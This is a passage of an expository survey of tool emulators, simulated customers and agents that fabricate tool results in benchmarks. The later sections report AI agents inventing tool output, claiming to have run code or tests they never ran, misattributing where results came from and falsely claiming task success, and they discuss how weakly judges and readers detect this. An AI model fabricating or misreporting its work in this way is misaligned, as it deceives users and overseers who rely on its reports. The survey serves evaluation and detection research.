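The result is misleading when someone uses it to support a larger claim. If a coding agent finishes the receipt function and reports that "the payment integration works", the passing test does not support that statement, because nothing has contacted the payment service. It would be accurate for the agent to report that the function passes its test with a mocked service and that nobody has tried it with the real one. A count of passing tests can mislead in the same way, since 40 tests that use the same mock all depend on its assumption about cents.

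A mock does more harm in production code than in test files. Suppose an agent working on a shop's software has no password for the payment service and makes the software return "approved" whenever it cannot connect to that service. Every test may still pass, but customers would receive goods without paying.

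## How emulator errors differ from the behaviour of real tools

A live emulator can make a new mistake in every reply, unlike the mock that returned dollars instead of cents. Emulators of very different tools still tend to make the same few kinds of error, some much easier to notice than others.

| Type of error | What the real tool does | What the emulator does | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
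| False success | Rejects a weather request that names no city | Returns a forecast | Someone who checks the call against the documentation |
| False failure | Stores a wildlife sighting at latitude 38.75 | Rejects the latitude as invalid | An agent or reader who knows which latitudes exist |
| Generic error message | Returns the service's own error code | Returns "invalid request" | Software that acts on the code, or someone who knows the service |
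| Unusually helpful error message | Returns a short, fixed message | Explains that the meeting overlaps with a lunch break | Probably nobody, until the agent meets the short message |
| Missed side effect | Marks a one-time password as used | Confirms the login but leaves the password valid | The agent, but only if it tries the password again |
| Forgotten change | Lists a file created earlier in the session | Lists the directory without the file | Whoever created the file and looks for it |
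| Invented identifier or date | Returns the ID of a stored booking | Makes up an ID in the right format | Anyone who tries the ID on the real service |
| Wrong wrapping | Returns the message inside a structure with a status field | Returns the message alone | Software that reads the status field |

Wrong wrapping can hide a failure. In EnvSimBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often returned only the message, without the status field. Liu and colleagues report that it matched the real reply on 15% of failing calls (there were only 20), compared with about 79% of successful calls that changed nothing. A program that checks only the status field would miss the failure, though an agent that reads the message can still tell that something went wrong.

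Missed side effects are harder to detect because, in EnvSimBench, models often missed them while still giving a perfect reply. On calls that should have made five or more changes, many of the models predicted none.

Some developers try to prevent invented replies. The emulator in *Firefly* (2026) returns a recorded reply when a call exactly matches a recorded one. Otherwise, a language model writes a reply based on the most similar recorded calls, or the agent receives an error if none of them applies. Exact copies of real output made up 78.9% of the replies the agent received. This design should greatly reduce invented identifiers, but it adds false failures, because a valid call that resembles nothing in the records gets an error even though the real API might have answered it.

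### Fourteen tools from an office suite

*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of simulator with a real service. The benchmark tests agents on personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark (an office suite with chat and calendars). These applications require an account and hold private data, so other researchers can't easily rerun the tasks on the real services.

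To build their simulators, the researchers first wrote valid calls by hand and ran them on the real service. A language model then altered these calls to make them fail, for example by omitting a required field, exceeding a numerical limit or combining contradictory arguments. The researchers ran the altered calls too and recorded the errors. Finally, a language model read the recordings and wrote a Python program for each tool. These programs store users, calendars and messages, so a new event is still there when the agent looks for it later.

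The researchers tested all 14 Lark tools on 50 recorded calls, 25 that had succeeded and 25 that had failed. They worked out what the account must have contained before each call and gave the simulator the same starting state, so a missing calendar or user could not explain a wrong reply. For comparison, they ran the same test on a baseline that had only the documentation.

| Measure | Documentation only | Code written from recorded calls |
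|---|---|---|
| Valid calls accepted | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Failing calls rejected | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| TF-IDF similarity | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| ROUGE | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| BLEU | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| METEOR | 0.32 | 0.87 |

The last four rows compare the wording of simulated and real replies on a scale from 0 to 1. TF-IDF gives more weight to rare words, ROUGE counts shared words and phrases much as BLEU does, and METEOR also counts different forms of the same word as matches.

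The baseline was right about success or failure on 29 of the 50 calls, only four more than if it had accepted every call. It accepted eight calls that should have failed and rejected 13 that should have succeeded. Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong rejections to constraints the baseline made up. They also report that it returned generic error messages, while the programs reproduced Lark's specific error codes and the nested structure of its replies.

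The programs' advantage probably comes mostly from the recordings, since a language model cannot work out a private error code from documentation that omits it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that code is better than a live emulator given the same recordings. The evidence would also be weaker if any of the 50 test calls had been used to write the programs.

### Where the errors come from

Documentation is a likely cause of false successes because it mostly describes calls that work. It often omits the service's rules, as do the API descriptions used to write mocks. It also tends to omit how a tool handles errors, which is why Wang and colleagues recorded real failures.

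The text that language models learn from probably has a similar gap. Programmers post many error messages online, but mostly when they need help with a persistent problem. They have little reason to write about a server that stops responding for thirty seconds and then recovers. Developers may also remove records of outages from an emulator's training data, as MirrorAPI's developers did.

A language model also tends to continue a text in a way that fits what came before. If an agent has found a flight, chosen a seat and entered the passenger's name, a booking reference fits better than a server error, but real servers can fail regardless of how well the earlier steps went.

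The same tendency can produce false failures, such as the unmet dependency that Gemini made up in EnvSimBench. Once a transcript contains one error, another is more plausible, which may be why annotators of one emulator noticed that errors tended to continue.

An emulator's prompt can make errors more or less likely. StableToolBench's prompt discouraged error messages, while the prompt in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) tells the emulator to validate every call first. Its sample messages name the exact problem, such as a missing "recipient" for an email tool. The simulator in *SynthTools* (2025) also identifies the first problem it finds and adds an HTTP status code, the number a web server returns to indicate success or failure. Many real tools return less specific errors, and an agent that has always been given the name of the missing argument has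 had little reason to learn to look it up.

These explanations are plausible, but none of the experiments separates one cause from another.

### When the first call fails

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents trained under ideal conditions come to expect immediate success, while real tools time out or return incomplete replies.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such failures matter. It tested 21 models on 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks, disrupting the tasks in 22 ways. To simulate a failure, the test software returned a fixed message to the agent's first call, such as a timeout or an authorisation error, and gave the agent another turn. The agent passed if it then made the right call.

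Other disturbances changed what the agent read before its first call. Some added typos to the request or reworded the tools' descriptions without changing their meaning. Others added a second tool with the same name as the right one, or a near-copy with a misleading name. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest option when the tool with "Budget" in its name is the more expensive one.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the undisturbed tasks and the number of percentage points it lost under each kind of disturbance.

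| Model | Undisturbed accuracy | Typing errors and rewording | Duplicate or similar tools | Misleading names and descriptions | Failed first call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9% | 3.4 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4% | 4.9 | 17.3 | 42.9 | 29.6 |
| ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B | 63.8% | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
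| SFT-Clean-4k-3B | 59.8% | 1.9 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |

Across all 21 models, scores fell by about 30 points when the first call failed and about 40 when names and descriptions were misleading, but by less than 5 when the rewording was harmless. Larger models were not reliably more robust. LoopTool-32B was more accurate than LoopTool-8B on undisturbed tasks, but its accuracy fell more when the first call failed.

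The last two models in the table were trained from the same starting model, ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning and SFT-Clean-4k-3B by imitating finished examples. When its first call failed, SFT-Clean-4k-3B got the next one right only about 2% of the time. If its examples contained no failed calls, it had never been shown how to respond to one.

Some of the lost points may reflect sensible behaviour. According to the authorisation message, the agent's credentials are invalid or expired, so repeating the call with the same credentials would be pointless. An agent that reported the problem to the user would still fail the test. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses more realistic faults, in which half of the retries after a timeout succeed but permission errors are permanent.

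The size of the effect in practice also depends on how often tools fail. Every task in this part of the benchmark began with a failed call. If 5% of first calls failed, o4-mini's accuracy would fall by about 1.4 points. It would fall by 11 points if 40% failed, which is roughly the failure rate in ToolBench after its parsing errors were fixed. The fall would probably be larger than that, because a retry would not have helped with APIs that had disappeared.

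The benchmark shows that an evaluation would miss this weakness if its emulator never simulated an outage. It can't show that emulation causes the weakness, because it doesn't compare agents trained on emulated tools with agents trained on real ones.

Training may not need to reproduce each failure exactly. Zhou and colleagues trained another version of the 3-billion-parameter ToolRL model on tasks with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading names, but no failed calls. Its score fell by 23.1 points when the first call failed, compared with 31.5 for the original. The new version stopped without making a second call about 240 times, compared with 380 for the original. It made slightly more wrong calls (about 462, compared with 428), so making a second call more often accounts for much of the improvement.

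### Customers who are too polite

Some benchmarks also use a language model to play the customer. Researchers have better evidence about the bias this introduces, because they can recruit people to play the same part.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out the 165 airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and compared the results with those of 31 simulated customers. The agent, its tools and the automatic check of the final database stayed the same.

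The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and its highest score was 77.8%. The simulators gave more information at the start, so the agent had less to find out. They were also more patient. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% for people. When something went wrong, simulators often suggested another approach where a person might have complained.

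The researchers conclude that simulated customers make the tasks easier. This is probably right, but the human participants were playing a role too. The agent could have failed the database check because a participant forgot to mention one of the requests in the instructions, and real customers don't forget what they want in quite the same way.

Agents succeeded less often with the four simulators trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions, since they did not otherwise behave much like real customers. A simulator can therefore make a benchmark harder without making it more realistic. In a small trial with 50 tasks, a prompt meant to correct the bias, based on the study's findings, made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more human but moved the agent's success rates further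 from those with people.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions on the retail tasks of the same benchmark. They used GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer, ran each task five times and selected three tasks at each level of success. With human customers in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on those it had completed in three of the five.

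The first result is partly a selection effect. A task with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the selected tasks were probably not as hard as they seemed. Selection can't easily explain the second result. The agent averaged 67.8% across all retail tasks, so tasks selected for a 60% success rate would tend to be slightly easier than that rate suggests, but people found them harder. With three tasks at each level, however, neither figure is precise.

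The results also depended on which model simulated the customer and which people it was compared with. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the agent's success rate on all the retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator that gives roughly the right score for one group of customers may therefore give a very inaccurate one for another.

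### Which way the bias runs

Liu, Chen and colleagues define the gap for an agent $\pi$ as the difference between its score in simulation, $\psi_s$, and its score on the same measure in reality, $\psi_r$:

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

A positive gap means the simulation makes the agent look better than it is. The most favourable simulated customer on τ-bench produced a gap of 14.2 points. The gap was negative for emulated APIs in a study by Guo and colleagues, where agents scored lower with GPT-4o as the emulator than with the real APIs.

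The direction can even depend on the agent. Suppose that a share $v$ of an agent's calls are valid, and that the emulator accepts a share $a$ of invalid calls and rejects a share $r$ of valid ones. The gap in the rate of successful calls is then

$$G = (1-v)\,a - v\,r.$$

The documentation-only baseline for Lark accepted 8 of 25 failing calls and rejected 13 of 25 valid ones, so $a$ is 0.32 and $r$ is 0.52. If these rates held for every agent, the emulator would overstate the share of valid calls for any agent whose true share is below about 38% and understate it for any agent above that.

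| Valid calls | Calls that succeed in the emulator | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35.2% | +15.2 points |
| 60% | 41.6% | −18.4 points |
| 90% | 46.4% | −43.6 points |

The emulator would also make good and bad agents look much more alike. The difference between an agent with 60% valid calls and one with 90% would shrink from 30 points to less than 5, which could easily go undetected in a small benchmark. These rates are for single calls, and the effect on whole tasks would depend on how well each agent recovers from a false failure.

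A developer therefore has to measure the direction of the bias for each combination of emulator, tasks and agents, rather than assume that the emulator is too easy or subtract a standard correction from its scores. For simulated customers, Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest testing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents keep the same ranking. For tools, a developer can replay a sample of valid and invalid calls on the real service and report $a$ and $r$ separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error is more common.

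## What emulation shows about an agent's fabricated tool results

Emulators are asked to write tool results, but agents sometimes write them unasked and then treat or report them as real. For example, a coding agent might report that twelve tests passed when it never ran them.

In a "Turing test" by Guo and colleagues, annotators couldn't reliably tell tool results written by a language model from real ones. Agents run on the same kind of model and also produce text, so an agent can write a convincing tool result when nobody has asked for one.

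Emulation shows that language models can fabricate plausible tool results, so a tidy test report from an agent is weak evidence that the tests ran. It doesn't show how often agents fabricate results.

Emulation also doesn't show whether an agent means to deceive anyone. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the numbers into its answer. The model had no laptop and no tool for running code. In another case, o3 told a user that it had needed a whole weekend to read some documents, though reading them had taken 36 seconds.

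The second claim makes little sense as a lie, because the user would have preferred 36 seconds. A person given the same task might have said it truthfully, and a model trained on human writing may have written what that person would. A false report that tests passed is harder to judge, because it could come from the same imitation or be a lie that makes the agent's work look better.

### Better examples, fewer instructions

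An emulator's prompt usually contains the tool's documentation, an instruction to be realistic, and often a few real replies. An agent that fabricates tool results lacks this help. Its instructions cover a task such as fixing a bug or booking a flight, not keeping invented results consistent, so if it makes up a directory listing, it may well make up a different one ten steps later.

In other ways, the agent is better placed than an emulator to produce a convincing result. If it has already run a project's tests six times, its context contains six real reports with the right test names, layout and typical running time. To fake a seventh, it only has to copy the sixth and change the time. An emulator also has to answer whatever call comes next, while a single false "all tests passed" may be enough to end the agent's task.

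Emulated and fabricated results also usually appear in different places. An emulated result appears where the agent expects a tool's reply. In software that uses a model's built-in function calling, only the program that runs the tools writes there, so a fabricated result normally ends up in the agent's own message. Someone with the full transcript can notice that no tool result supports the message, but a user who reads only the final summary can't.

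Emulation therefore indicates fairly well how convincing one short, familiar fabricated result can be, but it is a poor guide to how convincing a long series of fabricated results would be.

### An empty result after a cancelled call

yurukusa's *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects reports from users of Claude Code, which can run several tool calls at once. If one fails, the software may cancel the others, and their results come back empty or as a cancellation notice. According to the reports, the model Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes filled the gap with the output it expected, such as a plausible command result or a note that a task was done. In one report, it also made up an instruction from the user.

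This evidence is second-hand. The page's author, who sells a handbook on such failures, summarises the reports without reproducing the transcripts, so readers can't judge how convincing the invented output was. The reports also leave out any fabrications that nobody noticed.

The model's developer has reported some supporting evidence. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's May 2026 system card for the model, lists several failures from the card. In one, Claude claimed to be looking after pull requests (proposed code changes) when it wasn't. In another, it made up a check of which model was associated with a transcript.

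An agent can also make real tool calls but misreport, deliberately or not, where its answer came from. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, describes a task on a university's financial-aid portal where the researchers had removed the tool for reading applications. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o called other tools, then reported their conclusions as if they came from the missing one. In a different task, Gemini 3 Flash reported a result without calling any tool. Counting tool calls would reveal only the second fabrication.

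### How often agents fabricate results

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured what an agent does when a tool returns nothing usable. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as a bank balance or a patient's blood test, and made every call fail. Some calls returned an error, and others returned the status "ok" but no usable value.

A response counted as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or refused for a made-up reason, such as a lack of permission. The table gives the share of dishonest responses, with 86 questions in each row.

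| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Prompt to base the answer on the tool's value |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" instead of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| An unreadable value, such as "#Zx!!" | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A reply without the necessary field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
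| A server error, reported as an error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A timeout, reported as an error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

When the tool reported its failure, the model nearly always reported it too. Almost all the dishonest responses came when the model had to infer from the tool's reply that something was wrong. This fits the Claude Code reports about empty results, though some of those results included a cancellation notice, which should have been enough to alert the model.

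The highest rates overstate how often the model wrote something convincing, because they include replies that would fool nobody. For example, "The current balance is [REDACTED]" counts as dishonest for presenting a useless reply as an answer.

The prompt also mattered. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, 24.7% of responses were dishonest, although the researchers ran that test slightly differently. Of the prompts they tested, CrewAI's has the firmest instruction to give a final answer. They also read the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. An instruction to always produce an answer may have some of the same effect as a request for emulation.

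The dishonest share fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when an extra instruction made the model write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. Such a simple change would probably have helped less if the model had been trying to deceive anyone. However, every tool reply in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The result doesn't show how often the instruction makes a model reject a good reply.

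Other agents never receive a reply because their call doesn't run. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models on calendar, weather, medical and retail tasks. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs contained a tool result that no tool had produced. These figures are minimums because the detection rule missed about a third of the fabrications that a model judge found.

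Much of the problem came from the software around the models. The models wrote their tool calls as ordinary text, and the software allowed a call and a final answer in the same response. When a response contained both, the software accepted the answer and never ran the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model executed no call.

Fabrication comes closest to emulation when the model writes a tool call, nothing stops it there, and it continues with an answer that assumes a reply. A program that stopped the model after each call would prevent this failure. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with Gurram's program and in 93.5% with built-in function calling.

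Ordinary code simulated the tools in these tests, but that doesn't seem to have caused the fabrications. Gurram also ran four OpenAI models on 80 other tasks, once with simulated tools and once with real ones. The models fabricated results in 13.8% of the runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of those with real tools, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Neither study shows how often agents fabricate tool results in ordinary use. Sethi and colleagues made every tool call fail, while Gurram's rates depend heavily on one program and on models that are now old.

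### A file that isn't there

A deliberately emulated tool exists only in the transcript. When Simia's emulator made up an airline customer's address and date of birth, no airline had a record that could contradict them. If an agent working for a real airline made up the same profile, the customer's record would show that it was false.

Suppose an agent reports that it saved `march_report.csv` and emailed it to the finance team. If it made this up, the disk will have no new file and the sent folder no message. Someone who checks both places doesn't have to judge the agent's wording, which can be perfect even when the state is wrong, as in EnvSimBench.

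Look-ups are harder to check because a real one leaves the data unchanged. If an agent reports that a warehouse has 14 chairs in stock, the stock records are the same whether or not the agent checked them. Someone can repeat the query, but the number may have changed since, and a matching number could be a lucky guess. To find out whether the look-up happened, they need the execution log, which the software around the model writes when it runs a call.

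This log has to be separate from the agent's account of its own work. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes coding agents that report confirmed results from processes that were stopped before they finished. When a Claude Code session gets too long, a summary replaces the earlier conversation, and a later session may have no other record of it. If the summary lists a stopped test run as completed, the agent can repeat the error without inventing anything new. A saved copy of the terminal output would show that the run never finished.

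In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) proposes a log that an agent can't forge. The software that runs each tool call stores a receipt and signs it with a secret key that the model never receives. The receipt contains the tool's name, digital fingerprints of the request and the reply, the number of results and a few key facts. If an agent reports five emails from Alice but the receipt records three, a program flags the mismatch. If the search never ran, there is no valid receipt.

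*PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of tools for agents that design genomes, uses a simpler rule. Any number that an agent states as fact counts as fabricated unless a tool call produced it.

A log shows that a call ran and what it returned, but that is not always enough to tell whether the task was done. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) reports that execution logs mislead some models that judge generated videos. A "success" status means only that the video program finished, and the video may still lack the event the user asked for. Similarly, a payment service can accept a refund request and reject it an hour later. The log of the first call would show that the request was accepted, but the customer's account would show no refund.

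*APEX-Agents* (2026) includes this kind of check in its grading. Its judge receives the agent's output and a log of the changes the agent's actions caused, but not the trajectory, so the agent's commentary during the task can't influence the grade.

An agent's score can change greatly depending on what evidence is checked. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on 306 runs when a program searched its answers for words from a reference text, but 5.6% on the same runs when Gurram checked the executed calls, their arguments, any resulting changes and the values in the answer. The model had run no tool in 94% of those runs, but its answers mentioned the right city or event.

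### When most flags are wrong

Rare fabrications are hard to find by reading, even for a reader who does better than chance. Take 10,000 tool results, of which 2% are forged. A reader flags 60% of the forged results and 40% of the real ones. A state check flags 95% and 1%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Let $b$ be the share of results that are forged, $d$ the share of forged results that get a flag, and $f$ the share of real results that get one. The chance that a flagged result is forged is then

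$$\Pr(\text{forged} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

| Method | Forged results flagged (of 200) | Real results flagged (of 9,800) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 120 | 3,920 | 3.0% |
| State check | 190 | 98 | 66.0% |

About 3% of the reader's flags are right, compared with 2% for flags placed at random, so they are almost useless. A developer who investigated all 4,040 flagged results would find 120 forgeries and miss 80.

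Catching more forged results would hardly help on its own. If the reader caught all 200 but still flagged 40% of the real results, only 4.9% of the flags would be right, because there are 49 real results for every forged one. A 40% false-alarm rate is not unreasonably high, given that most people who used the real computer in the VelLMes experiment took it for a decoy.

State checks can also be wrong. They could raise a false alarm if another program deleted the agent's file before the check, or miss a fabricated result if a file with the same name already existed. They also apply only to calls that should have changed something.

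Basu's published rates give a more realistic comparison. Signed receipts caught 91% of false claims and raised false alarms on 4% of clean responses. The best alternative, a classifier based on features of the response, caught 68% and raised false alarms on 10%. Two-thirds of the benchmark's responses contained a false claim, so 98% of the receipt system's flags and 93% of the classifier's would have been correct. If only 2% of responses had contained one, those figures would have been 32% and 12%.

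The 91% detection rate may be slightly too high, because the benchmark contains six kinds of false claim in equal numbers and their separate detection rates average 87%. Basu also made the false claims by editing correct responses. For example, he imitated a fabricated call by inserting a reference to a call that didn't exist. An agent's own fabrications may contain no such reference, which would make them harder to match against a receipt.

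Crude automatic checks can also raise many false alarms. One of Gurram's rules withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned, so list numbering and parts of dates triggered it.

### Tests of human and model readers

No published study appears to have directly tested whether people or models can tell real tool output from results that an agent made up without being asked to. Some similar-sounding studies test something else. In *TRACER* (2026), for example, a judge picks the model-written conversation from a pair, but its prompt hides the tools' outputs and limits it to considering the language of the dialogue.

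*AgentHallu* (2026) comes closer, because it tests whether models can find the step at which a hallucination entered a real agent's trajectory. But its hallucinations include many errors besides invented tool results. It also excludes every trajectory on which all four of its model judges agreed, so it measures how models do on difficult cases, not on a typical mixture.

The best evidence on whether people notice fabricated results is a by-product of Gurram's study. Three annotators marked 100 runs as correct or incorrect, using a description of each task but not the tools' true output. Gurram could check 85 of these runs against that output. A majority of the annotators marked 32 of those 85 as correct, but in eight of the 32 the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result instead. The annotators agreed closely with one another, so a second opinion would seldom have helped.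 However, nobody had asked them to look for fabrications, and people who knew what to look for might have done better.

For models, the closest evidence concerns false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the final state shows otherwise. This includes both fabricated results and honest mistakes, such as changing the wrong booking. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs of τ²-Bench and found that false success made up 45 to 48% of failures in the domains where only the agent could act, but 3% in telecom, where the customer could act too.

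Advani tested five model judges with five kinds of prompt, and none was good at detecting false successes. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen run without one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best judge reached 0.65 on τ²-Bench, even with the full task description, and the judges reached only 0.54 on the call records of AppWorld, a second benchmark. On τ²-Bench, they relied on confident closing language instead of checking whether anything had changed.

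The text of a run can still help identify false successes. Simple detectors based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on τ²-Bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, on tasks absent from their training data, so false successes differ from other runs in ways that the model judges missed. But the detectors learned those differences from runs labelled by their final state, so training them still required checking the environment.
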